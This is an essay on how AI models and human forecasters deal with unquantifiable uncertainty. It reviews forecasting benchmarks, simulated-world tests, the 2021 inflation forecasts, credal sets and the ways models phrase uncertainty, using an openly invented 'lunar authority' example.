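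The 17.3 points therefore measure how far reasoning moves models away from one option, and whether that is a mistake depends on the item. It would be fairer to score the forecasts once the outcomes are known, using probabilities. A separate score could measure whether the model correctly said that comparable cases were lacking.

### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg's urns avoid this scoring problem because the model chooses between urns instead of answering a question. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered small open models a cash prize for drawing a red ball. The models could draw from an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls or from one with 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most chose the known urn almost every time, a much stronger preference than people usually show. A version of Olmo 3 seemed indifferent between the urns, but its choices turned out to follow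 the order of the options.

In the researchers' sample prompt, the bettor wins only by drawing a red ball, so choosing the known urn is consistent with believing that the unknown urn holds fewer red balls. Ellsberg's contradiction arises only if the bettor also chooses the known urn when the winning color is black.

Even a model that avoided the unknown urn for both colours might only be repeating a published answer, since Ellsberg's problem and the answer most people give have been in print since 1961. Copying people could also produce a stronger preference than people have. If 65% of people choose the known urn, a model that always gives the most common answer would choose it 100% of the time.

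Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a pattern that fits this explanation. They gave classic questions from psychology to 12 models, all now old. On the six questions about preferences, larger or newer models gave more of the irrational answers that people typically give. Claude 2 did so on one question and Claude 3 Opus on four. On the ten questions about beliefs, larger or newer models gave more correct answers. Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback partly explains the human-like preferences. If so, a model could learn from people to avoid the unknown urn without recognizing that the odds are missing.

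The earlier example of an urn picked at random from a warehouse could help separate the two explanations. If the warehouse records show that half of all the balls are red and that every urn holds the same number of balls, the chance of drawing red is 50%, even though the mix in this urn is unknown. A model that recognizes this has no reason to avoid the urn, while a model that reacts to the familiar wording would probably still avoid it. The opposite test would remove the wording but keep an option with unknown odds, for example by offering a choice between two mining leases, only one of which has a record of similar cases.

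## What the forecasting record shows

Forecasts of real events are a cleaner test than Ellsberg's problem in one respect, because a model may have read the usual answer to that problem but can't have read the result of an election that hasn't happened yet. AI systems have become very good at such forecasts. How much their record reveals about situations without a reference class depends on the questions and the scoring.

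### Level with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, superforecasters still led. The best model in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101. Nine months later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. The institute acknowledges that the comparison is weaker because it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate how they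 would do on today's questions.

Results from the forecasting website Metaculus support the same conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company Preseen came third, behind two humans, in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest of about fifty questions. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first.

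Metaculus also pits a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters. If an event happens, the bots score

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03 against the professionals, which is like giving 41% to an event that happens when the professionals gave it 50%. Their average was −1.25 in spring 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*) and −0.26 that summer, which is like 49.9% against 50%. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

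### What the tournaments ask

Many ForecastBench questions come from templates that a computer fills in with data on share prices, economic statistics or armed conflicts. A new system typically has 225 resolved questions of this kind within about ten days. One question in Metaculus's spring tournament was how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and every question in the tournament resolved within months. Such questions have short horizons, clear rules for deciding the answer and plenty of similar past cases. De Neufville thinks the main advantage of AI forecasters is that they can support almost every part of a forecast with historical base rates, doing in half an hour what would take him a week. That advantage is largest on questions like these, which have base rates to draw on.

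ForecastBench also takes questions from prediction markets. The institute considers these a better test of human-like skill because they often concern novel, one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute's own examples include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which climate records do much to answer. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the dispute, but the example supports its point.

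It also points out that systems can see the market price. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated that, as of 11 August, none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A good score on an unusual question may therefore reflect the traders' judgment, since an AI system can repeat their price without noticing that the question is unusual.

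The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots tells them to put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This is good advice for the tournament, where 67% of the yes-or-no questions in spring resolved "no". In March 2020, the same advice would have favoured a forecast of another week with about 281,000 unemployment claims.

Failures on rare, unprecedented questions barely change an average score. Suppose a system has a Brier score of 0.10 on 495 ordinary questions and a very poor 0.50 on five unprecedented ones. Its overall score is 0.104, only 0.004 worse than that of a system that scored 0.10 on all 500. A system that matches superforecasters on average could be either kind.

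Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters a question much like the one about the lunar authority: how likely is a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres? One answered 1% and the other 2.2%. The same two systems had given 7% and 8.8% for halving the rate of colds and similar infections by 2040. The post set the treaty figures aside because it judged that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at. That may be right, but a reader could not tell so from the 2.2% figure alone.

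### Worlds replayed a thousand times

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on simulated worlds, which, unlike real history, can be rerun to see how often an event happens. The researchers paused each simulation, wrote a report on its state and recent history, and asked the models what would happen next. They then continued the simulation from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city floods in 200 of the 1,000 replays, the probability of a flood is 20%.

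Because the researchers knew the true probability q, they could drop the part of the Brier score that comes from chance and score only (p − q)², where p is the stated probability. This works even for a world that nobody will see again.

For rare events they used a different measure, because the Brier score treats saying 15% when the truth is 1.5% as no worse than saying 63.5% when the truth is 50%. Their measure counts the excess in bits:

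q × log₂(q / p) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − p))

On this scale the penalty for the first mistake is 0.16 bits, about three times the penalty for the second. For quantities such as population, the models gave several percentiles, which the researchers scored against the spread of outcomes across the replays.

The researchers used three simulations. They ran 15 cities with no player in Micropolis, an open version of the city-building game SimCity. In FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-run civilizations compete, they paused eight games at turn 60. They used Starsim to simulate an epidemic in four regions of 5,000 people. In each case they compared the language models with a baseline that averages what happened in the other cities, games or regions.

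| What the models forecast | Models that beat the baseline |
|---|---|
| City: events with a probability between 5% and 95% | 17 of 24 |
| City: events with a probability of 5% or less | 16 of 24 |
| City: quantities | 11 of 24 |
| Strategy game: events between 5% and 95% | 0 of 24 |
| Strategy game: events of 5% or less | 9 of 24 |
| Strategy game: quantities | 0 of 24 |
| Epidemic: new infections without a vaccine | 19 of 24 |

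More capable models generally scored better, but on the strategy game's 5–95% events the link with capability was weak. The researchers requested each model's lowest reasoning setting, so the results probably understate what the best systems can do. Some of the error was unavoidable because the models saw only a written report, while the replays started from the full state of the game. But some of it was avoidable, since in the epidemic a set of textbook equations that used only the report beat 17 of the 24 models.

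### Rare events too high, growth too low

Every model overestimated the rare events. In the cities, the true probability of these events averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. In the strategy game, the true probability averaged 2%, and the forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%.

Part of the overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They picked events that had turned out to be rare in the replays, so almost any mistake had to be an overestimate. Even a well-calibrated forecaster's estimates, based only on the report, would look too high on these questions. The comparison with the baseline is more informative, because the baseline also had no information about which events would be rare, yet it beat eight models in the cities and 15 in the strategy game.

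When forecasting quantities, the models erred in the other direction. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile 25% of the time. When the models forecast the strategy game 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded it 55.8% of the time on average across the models. The ranges between their 5th and 95th percentiles should have contained 90% of outcomes, but contained 22% to 77%, depending on the model.

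Lee and colleagues then looked for the same error in real measles records from US states, for seasons starting between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts made 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the predicted 75th percentile 82.3% of the time, averaged over 28 models. Every model's rate was above the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

A forecaster can easily make both errors at once, because one concerns the probability of a particular event and the other concerns how much the world as a whole will change. For example, someone might put 10% on the capture of a particular city when the true probability is 2%, and also expect three captures in the whole game when eight is typical.

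In the strategy game, the two errors may also share a cause. The models' probabilities correlated only weakly with the true ones (0.19, compared with 0.47 for the baseline). Forecasts that vary little from question to question will be too high for rare events and too low for events that usually happen. On the 5–95% events, every model's forecasts were too low on average. The models with the lowest forecasts overall did best on rare events but worse on the others, so simply telling a model to raise or lower its probabilities would not fix both errors.

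The strategy game is also the closest of the three to a change of regime. At turn 60, the civilizations had hardly begun to capture cities, destroy them or build wonders (the game's great monuments), and most quantities grew strongly afterwards. The report's history was accurate but described a phase that was about to end. For quantities, predicting the average change from the other games gave an error of 0.070, while the best model's error was 0.402.

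Whether this counts as risk depends on what information the forecaster has. A forecaster with records of several other games can count what happened after turn 60 in each, but one with only the report faces a structural break that has not yet produced any data. The models were somewhere in between, since they had presumably read about such games and could have known that wars and wonders come later. They could have given much wider ranges to express doubt about the size of the change, but the ranges they gave were too narrow, in the wrong place or both.

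### The inflation forecasts of 2021

Human forecasters made a similar mistake in 2021, when US consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93%. Stevanović (2026), in *Who Saw It Coming?*, averaged the forecasts published during the year. The Congressional Budget Office's forecasts averaged 2.65%, and those in a survey of professional forecasters averaged 3.89%. Even the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's daily estimate, which used current petrol prices, averaged only 4.49%.

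More elaborate methods didn't help. Stevanović used each method to forecast inflation over the next twelve months from data up to December 2020. A simple model based on inflation's own recent values forecast 3.52%. Five machine-learning methods using about 128 economic series forecast 3.00% on average. A model whose parameters could drift over time forecast 1.73%, because it had adapted to the falling prices of the pandemic's first months. Tests for structural breaks couldn't have found this break because it occurred in the period being forecast.

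The simple model did much better when Stevanović fitted it only to 1973–1980, the years of the oil shocks. It then forecast 6.19%. When he added the errors the model would have made in 1978 to the original forecast, he got 6.83%, almost exactly right for the year. The monthly forecasts were less accurate, with 4.65% for October when the actual figure was 11.51%. When he instead used the average errors from 1973 to 1980, the forecast was 5.00%.

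On this account, forecasters in 2021 had a usable reference class but counted the wrong cases. Stevanović argues that they could have known this at the time, because by December 2020 supply chains were under record pressure, oil prices were rising and monetary policy was loose. But he published this argument after the event. He reports that in May 2021 he used the 1970s to forecast high inflation, though prices had already been accelerating for months by then, and he acknowledges that the method worked because the two periods turned out to be alike. Loose money after the 2008 financial crisis also reminded some people of the 1970s, but high inflation did not follow. As with the lunar authority, the answer depended mostly on which class someone chose.

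People seem to have based their expectations on the inflation they had lived through. In February 2021, the median American over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, expected 4.0% inflation over the next year, while the median American under 40 expected 3.0%. Stevanović tested whether a language model would show the same pattern. He gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o the data available at four dates in 2021 and told them to forecast as an economist active since the early 1970s, as one who started in the mid-2000s, or with no biography. He ran each combination five times per model. The table gives the average forecasts for 2021.

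| Data available in | "Experienced" economist | "Young" economist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 points |
| April | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 points |
| October | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 points |

Forecasts made without a biography fell between those made with the "experienced" and "young" biographies. In their written reasoning, the models treated rapid growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation when given the "experienced" biography, but dismissed it as noise when given the "young" one, because it had predicted nothing after 2008.

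Both models' training data almost certainly included accounts of what happened in 2021. Stevanović assumes that this raised every forecast by the same amount and so did not affect the gap. The assumption could fail because the "experienced" prompt mentions the oil embargo and stagflation, and later articles about 2021 use the same words. He replies that recall of those articles would not explain why the gap shrank as real data came in.

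Even if he is right, the experiment shows that a model can draw on a different period when told which one, not that it would notice by itself that recent decades had stopped being a good guide. Running the same biographies on data from 2010 would help show whether the "experienced" one makes forecasts more accurate or merely higher.

### Errors that models share

Asking several models guards against error only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) put 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. The models' errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. The study cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd.

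The 0.77 correlation overstates how alike the models' thinking is, because part of it comes from how the events turned out. Two perfect forecasters of a coin toss would both say 50% every time, so their errors would correlate perfectly even though neither had made a mistake. But the three models did share a real bias, since all of them put the chance of "yes" too high, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The Metaculus crowd's Brier score was 0.084, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models, so better forecasts were possible, at least for people who could read the news at the time.

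Models may have learned some of these errors from people. Before the release of ChatGPT, the crowd's forecasts were too high or too low on much the same topics as the models' later forecasts, with a correlation of 0.87. After the release, the correlation was −0.28. Spiro concludes that the models inherited human biases, which would fit the worry that they repeat conventional opinion. But each correlation is based on only five topics, and even 0.87 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

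When two AI forecasters give an unprecedented treaty probabilities of 1% and 2.2%, their agreement is weak evidence that the figure has a sound basis, because both may have drawn on the same commentators.

### Topics and news

Accuracy also depends on the subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 prediction-market questions about events after the models' training, with 25 questions on each of six topics. Without any news, GPT-5 was right on 84% of the geopolitical questions but only 52% of the sport questions. With 25 questions per topic, the standard errors are about 7 and 10 points, so this difference is probably real, but the order of the topics in between is unreliable.

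The high score in geopolitics, a subject full of one-off events, may reflect the kind of questions used. Many are about whether something dramatic will happen by a certain date, and usually it doesn't. A model can do well by answering "no" without knowing anything about the particular crisis. If that explains the 84%, the score reflects how rarely dramatic events happen in general and would be a poor guide to the model's accuracy when one does happen.

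Forecasts of AI progress have erred the other way. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. One example Alexander gives is the 5% chance they assigned, in the summer of 2026, to AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, within the year. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so one such miss proves little. Repeated misses in the same direction are more informative, and in effect they form a reference class for forecasts about AI. A forecaster could use them to raise the next estimate, as long as progress keeps exceeding forecasts.

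Karkar and Chopra found mixed results when they added up to ten news excerpts to each question, although news should help a forecaster notice that something has changed. GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rose from 40% to 68%, while DeepSeek-R1's on entertainment fell from 68% to 40%. One model correctly judged it unlikely that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, but changed its answer when given headlines suggesting that such a rise was likely. In another case, the news led a model to confuse a research programme called MATS with a trucking show with the same initials. GPT-5, the newest of the four models tested, did not lose accuracy on any topic, so better models may be less easily misled.

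Searching for news gives clearer benefits. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replayed 230 prediction-market events to 12 models. At several dates during each event, a model could search news articles published up to that day. The search tools improved the Brier score of all 12 models. With the tools, the average score also improved as an event went on, from 0.670 over its first third to 0.606 over its last, and the gains were largest where the models recorded the most new evidence. Without them, the scores stayed flat. (Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, so these scores are not comparable with those cited earlier.) Every model still did worse than the market, which scored 0.498, while the best model scored 0.546.

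The models therefore respond to news, but not always by the right amount. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues told the models one true fact about what would happen after turn 60, then repeated the question. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than 5 points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the change was so often wrong that, on average, the new forecasts were no better than the old ones. For example, a model may correctly lower its forecast for the lunar authority after a budget leak, but lower it from 50% to 45% when it should have gone to 10%.

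### When the world changes after training

Even when no one asks for a forecast, a model can get questions about events that happened after its training. In January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. An assistant whose training ended in 2025 was trained on many texts that describe Maduro as president and none that describe him as a prisoner. If a user asks why the United States captured him, the question looks just like one with a false premise, and the assistant may reply that the capture never happened.

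The habit behind such a denial is usually reasonable. If a dramatic event had happened in 2019, the training text would be full of it, so its absence is strong evidence that the story is false. But its absence is no evidence at all if the event is dated 2026, after the training text ends. The assistant can recognize this without knowing anything about Venezuela, by comparing the date of the supposed event with the end of its training, and it should then say that it can't tell. The experiments on outdated questions suggest that models don't reliably abstain in such cases.

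If the assistant searches, it only has to look up the answer. But a system that searches only when its confidence is low, like the one for medical questions, would not check who governs Venezuela, because its training data agree on the answer and its confidence stays high even after that answer changes. A safer rule would be to search whenever the answer could have changed since training, however confident the model is.

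The assistant also has to believe the new reports it finds, though in the first hours there may be only a few and they will contradict thousands of older documents. But accepting every headline also leads to errors, as the tariff example shows. Good Judgment gives another example from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures traders swung towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. This is one example, chosen by a company that sells forecasts, but a forecaster who treats every shock as a new regime will also be wrong most of the time.

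### No score for a refusal

A model would get no credit on any of these benchmarks for correctly deciding that a question had no usable odds, because they all require a number. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye and colleagues replaced every unusable forecast with equal probabilities for all answers. An explanation that no comparable cases exist would therefore count as 50% on a yes-or-no question, the same as a confident forecast about a fair coin. In the epidemic simulation, Lee and colleagues excluded from their comparison with general capability a model that had answered only 21 of 24 questions about vaccination.

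If a model has even a slight but accurate hunch, stating it earns a better Brier score on average than answering 50%. Developers who tune a system for these scores have no reason to preserve any tendency to decline to forecast.

A forecasting question needs a list of possible answers and a rule for choosing between them, so nobody could have written one about the wheel before its invention. Ye and colleagues also removed events for which their news collection held too little evidence for an informed forecast. This makes the test of research skill fairer, but it excludes many of the cases in which a good forecaster would say they had no basis for a prediction.

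## How a model could honestly report that no probability is warranted

Outside a benchmark, a forecaster doesn't have to answer with a number. Suppose a user asks a language model whether the lunar authority will fail in its first year, and the model finds two groups of past cases that somewhat resemble the authority. Using the same invented figures as before, suppose 5% of new intergovernmental bodies and 30% of new licensing agencies close within a year. The model could report this in at least six ways.

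| Form | Example | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | "A 12% chance of failing" | How little supports the number |
| Range | "Between 5% and 30%" | Where the two ends come from |
| Credal set | "Failing has a 5% to 30% chance, and losing some powers is likelier than failing" | Which of the admissible forecasts to act on |
| Number with a rating of the evidence | "About 12%, on very weak evidence" | What is wrong with the evidence |
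| Scenarios without odds | "It could fail if its main funder pulls out or a court rejects its charter" | How seriously to take each scenario |
| Reasoned refusal | "No past cases are similar enough to give a sound probability, because..." | What to do about the lease |

The range is less misleading than the single number, but it looks like a statistical interval. A user may assume that the model has some reason to exclude 50%, when it has only found two rates that disagree. A credal set can also express relations between outcomes, which helps when there are more than two of them. A single number with a rating of the evidence is probably the most practical form, because the user can put the number in a budget and still know how weak the evidence is, although the rating is easily lost once someone copies the number into a spreadsheet.

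"50%" is a complete answer for the coin, and the other forms would add nothing useful. No numerical form works for an event like the invention of the wheel, because nobody could have described it beforehand.

### What an honest message contains

A bare "I don't know" gives the user nothing to check. A better message about the authority names the classes the model tried, explains why they fail, lists what would change the judgment and adds whatever the model can still say:

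> I can't give a well-founded probability that the authority will fail in its first year. About 5% of new intergovernmental bodies close that early, as do about 30% of new licensing agencies. The authority resembles both, and I found no past cases that show which rate to use. A signed budget for the second year would make failure much less likely, and the exit of a founding government would make it more likely. If a lease application costs $1 million and brings in $5 million if the authority survives, applying is worthwhile as long as the chance of survival is above 20%, and the first-year survival rates for the two groups are about 95% and 70%.

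Someone could show that any part of this is wrong by looking up the two rates, finding a closer precedent or seeing whether a founding government leaves. The last two sentences may be all the mining company needs, since it can decide without settling whether the chance of failure is 5% or 30%.

If the user wants one line, the model can write that the closest precedents range from 5% to 30% but that neither fits well.

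### Climate scientists, spies and central bankers

A 2010 guidance note from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) sets out two separate scales for use in IPCC reports. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. Likelihood expresses probabilities in words, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Report writers choose how to express uncertainty according to what they know. If the processes behind a quantity are poorly understood, they assign neither a confidence level nor a probability, and instead describe the evidence and explain what the outcome depends on. They give a full probability distribution only when they know the most about the quantity.

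In its 2021 report on the physical science, the panel made both kinds of statement about sea level. Under very high emissions, it put the likely rise by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 metres. It added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, because of "deep uncertainty in ice-sheet processes", and gave that figure low confidence but no probability. A coastal planner can use the likely range for an ordinary sea wall and the 2-metre figure for a nuclear power station.

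Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, requires US intelligence analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgment. It forbids putting both in the same sentence, because readers confuse "high confidence" with "high probability". Analysts must also explain what causes their uncertainty and, where appropriate, name indicators that would change it. But the directive's scale of likelihood runs from "almost no chance" to "almost certain" and has no entry for a missing probability, so an analyst who thinks that no probability is warranted has to explain this in ordinary prose.

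The two scales also define "likely" differently, as 66% to 100% in a climate report and 55% to 80% in an intelligence report. A language model was presumably trained on many reports of both kinds, so it should define such words when it uses them.

For years the Bank of England showed its uncertainty with fan charts, in which shaded bands around a central forecast together cover 90% of the probability. The Bank based their width partly on past forecast errors, which are a poor guide when the process being forecast changes. In a 2024 review for the Bank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations and conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly. He wanted it to publish alternative scenarios beside the central forecast, such as what would happen to inflation and interest rates if energy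 prices jumped.

### Adding estimates to scenarios

Readers can learn from a scenario without odds what to watch for, but not how much to spend preparing for it. To fill this gap, Carpenter and colleagues propose having insurance underwriters put estimates on written catastrophe scenarios. They sort possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate from past losses counts only the first group. Each round of scenario-writing moves some events out of the third group, and the underwriters then judge how often each would occur and what it would cost.

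Suppose the underwriters expect one scenario about once in 50 years, at a cost of $10 billion. That scenario adds $200 million a year to the expected loss, whereas an estimate from history alone adds nothing until the first disaster. Carpenter and colleagues argue for keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, working on several kinds of risk at once, and writing detailed stories that include causes and possible countermeasures. Details give an underwriter something to assess, but each added detail makes a story less probable while often making it more convincing.

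Carpenter and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help with this work. A language model could write a hundred scenarios in an afternoon, but every model tested on simulated worlds overestimated the chance of rare events, and these errors would add up across scenarios. If each of 100 scenarios has a true chance of 0.1% a year and the model gives each 1%, the expected total is one catastrophe a year instead of one a decade. The estimates are still useful for comparing scenarios and exposing disagreements, provided the report labels them as opinions.

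### Choosing with a range

A user who receives a range instead of a number still has to decide what to do. Suppose the mining company has its lease and must choose between building its own machines, renting them, and waiting. Building costs $75 million and brings in $100 million if the authority survives the year. Renting costs $10 million and brings in $15 million if the authority survives. Both bring in nothing if the authority fails, and waiting costs nothing. The company accepts the range of 5% to 30% for failure, so its credal set contains every probability of survival from 70% to 95%. The table gives the expected profit in millions of dollars.

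| Choice | Survival 70% | Survival 82.5% | Survival 95% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | −5.0 | +7.5 | +20.0 | −5.0 |
| Rent | +0.5 | +2.4 | +4.3 | +0.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Renting beats waiting at every probability in the range, so the company can rule out waiting. Building beats renting only if the probability of survival is above about 76%, so the range alone doesn't determine which of the two is better. Under the maxmin rule, the company picks the choice with the highest worst-case expected profit, which here is renting. If it used the midpoint of the range instead, it would build.

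*Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (2026) describes this rule for investors, along with a softer one that starts from a reference model and penalizes alternatives for departing from it.

Maxmin depends only on the most pessimistic end of the range. If the model found a third group of past cases in which 40% closed within a year, the worst case for renting would fall to a loss of $1 million, and the company would do nothing. The choice of comparison groups can therefore determine the decision. If the range ran from 0% to 100%, the company would avoid every venture that could lose money. The rule suits choices where a loss would be ruinous and the range has some support. It is a bad policy for a company that makes many small bets.

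### Why honest ranges are hard to reward

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that strict propriety doesn't extend to forecasts given as ranges. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) summarizes their result as showing that any score for ranges must either weaken the incentive to be honest or let more precise forecasts beat some imprecise ones.

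No strictly proper score can work for both ranges and exact probabilities. Suppose Ann believes only that the authority's chance of survival lies between 70% and 95%, while Ben believes it is exactly 80%. A strictly proper score must make Ben expect a better result from reporting 80% than from reporting Ann's range. It must also make Ann's range do at least as well as "80%" under every probability she considers possible, including 80%. These requirements contradict each other when the probability is 80%. Singh and colleagues proved that relaxing strict propriety to ordinary propriety leaves only scores that give every forecast the same result.

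They avoid the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user tells Ann beforehand how they will turn her range into a decision, for instance by averaging or taking the worst case, and pays her a share of the proceeds. Ann can then compare reports she previously could not rank. But if she knows the exact rule, she may be able to find a single probability that leads to the same decision and report that for the same pay. So the user instead tells her only that they will draw the rule at random after she reports.

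For a range from a to b, the user could draw a weight w between 0 and 1 and act on

w × a + (1 − w) × b

If w is 0.2, the range of 70% to 95% becomes 90%. Ann doesn't know w in advance, so she has to report both ends honestly to get the right decision for every possible w. If she reported 82.5% instead and the user paid her by the Brier score, she would expect to do worse by about 0.005.

That calculation assumes that Ann applies the same random weight w to her own beliefs, so that she too treats the chance as 90% when w is 0.2. But the actual outcome does not depend on w. Averaging the Brier score over w for an outcome y gives (m − y)² + v, where m is the middle of the reported range and v grows with its width. Models trained on single outcomes with this same formula learned false certainty. The scheme gives a forecaster who already thinks in ranges a reason to report them, but training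 a language model on these scores would push its ranges towards single points. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

The method also needs a decision in which different beliefs lead to different actions. The yes-or-no choice about the lease wouldn't work, because forecasters with very different beliefs could all recommend applying.

### A model that answers only when its variants agree

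One can also build a credal set from several versions of a model. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights) for each of three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained the adapters on resampled versions of the same data and with different settings, so the adapters represent choices that the data don't determine.

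The system gives each possible answer a lower and an upper probability, the lowest and highest that any of the five variants assigns to it. It commits to an answer only if that answer's lower probability is above the upper probability of every rival. If A has 55% to 80% and B has 10% to 30%, it answers A. If A has 35% to 80% and B has 10% to 45%, it returns both. Averaging the variants' probabilities would hide how much they differ, because five variants that each favour a different answer can have the same average as five that all spread their probability evenly.

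Free-form answers need more care, since the variants may phrase the same answer differently. A procedure called credal decoding writes out partial answers and drops one only if some finished answer is more probable under every variant than any completion of the partial answer. The variants then judge which finished answers mean the same thing. The system adds any probability left on answers it never wrote out to every answer's upper bound, so an incomplete search makes it more cautious.

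On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage that a set of free-form questions was about, the commitment rate fell from 31–48% to 4–8%, without anyone having to choose a confidence threshold.

Most of the gain in accuracy came from having five variants, and little from the credal rule. On the free-form questions, the Gemma model's surest four fifths of answers were right 85.0% of the time with the credal rule, 84.5% with the same five variants averaged, and 79.5% with the original model. The rule helped more when the evidence was bad. On another set of questions, it separated altered passages from intact ones with an AUROC of 0.88, while the averaged variants reached at most 0.72.

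The same bounds improve Chow's rule, the standard rule for abstaining, by accounting for doubt about the probability itself. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses κ points, the model answers only if the lower probability is at least κ / (1 + κ). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that put the probability of the authority's survival between 60% and 95% would abstain because 60% is below the threshold, even though the midpoint, 77.5%, is above it.

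But a narrow interval shows only that the five variants agree, and they can agree on a question that has no reference class. They all come from one pretrained model, so they share its mistakes, as Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge. If the training text is full of confident commentary about the lunar authority, the five may agree closely and commit. Safety training made the Gemma variants agree on harmful requests, where they committed 97% of the time, usually to a refusal, compared with 38% on harmless ones.

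### Borrowing people's words

A model can also put its uncertainty into ordinary words. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 papers on this and found that most rely on simple prompting and use only numbers. They argue that models should learn from how people express doubt, which depends on the topic, the stakes and the listener. In their own tests of five commercial models, calibration errors reached 44%. Some models used strengthening and weakening words perfectly, while others used their most confident wording when they were wrong.

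Their review of research on people also found that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. People take the word to mean something more likely when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if the two are equally common. They also hedge out of politeness, especially with someone of higher status. A model that copied this habit would hedge more with an important customer, who would learn nothing about the lunar authority from the extra hedging.

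Listeners take a round number like 50 as approximate and a number like 52 as exact, so a model with weak evidence should prefer "about 10%" to "12%". The forecast of 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China is too precise, because nothing about that question supports a decimal place. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that vague words can be an advantage where precise probabilities are not available. That seems right if the model gives a reason for being vague. Without a reason, "It's possible that the authority will fail" doesn't distinguish a sound institution from a doomed one.

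Words that express uncertainty may not mean the same thing when a model uses them as when a person does. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that models diverge from people in how they express uncertainty in language. The test in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) is one way to check a particular model. It has the model assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and compares the answers with published averages for people.

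### What readers do with a warning

People notice how confident an answer sounds. In experiments for *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants saw a geography question and the start of a model's reply, such as "It is most likely", and chose whether to use the reply or look the answer up. In every language tested, they relied more on strongly worded replies than on weak or moderate ones. But the wording that models use by default is a poor guide to their internal confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, which found a persistent gap between how confident models' explanations make users and the models' internal probabilities.

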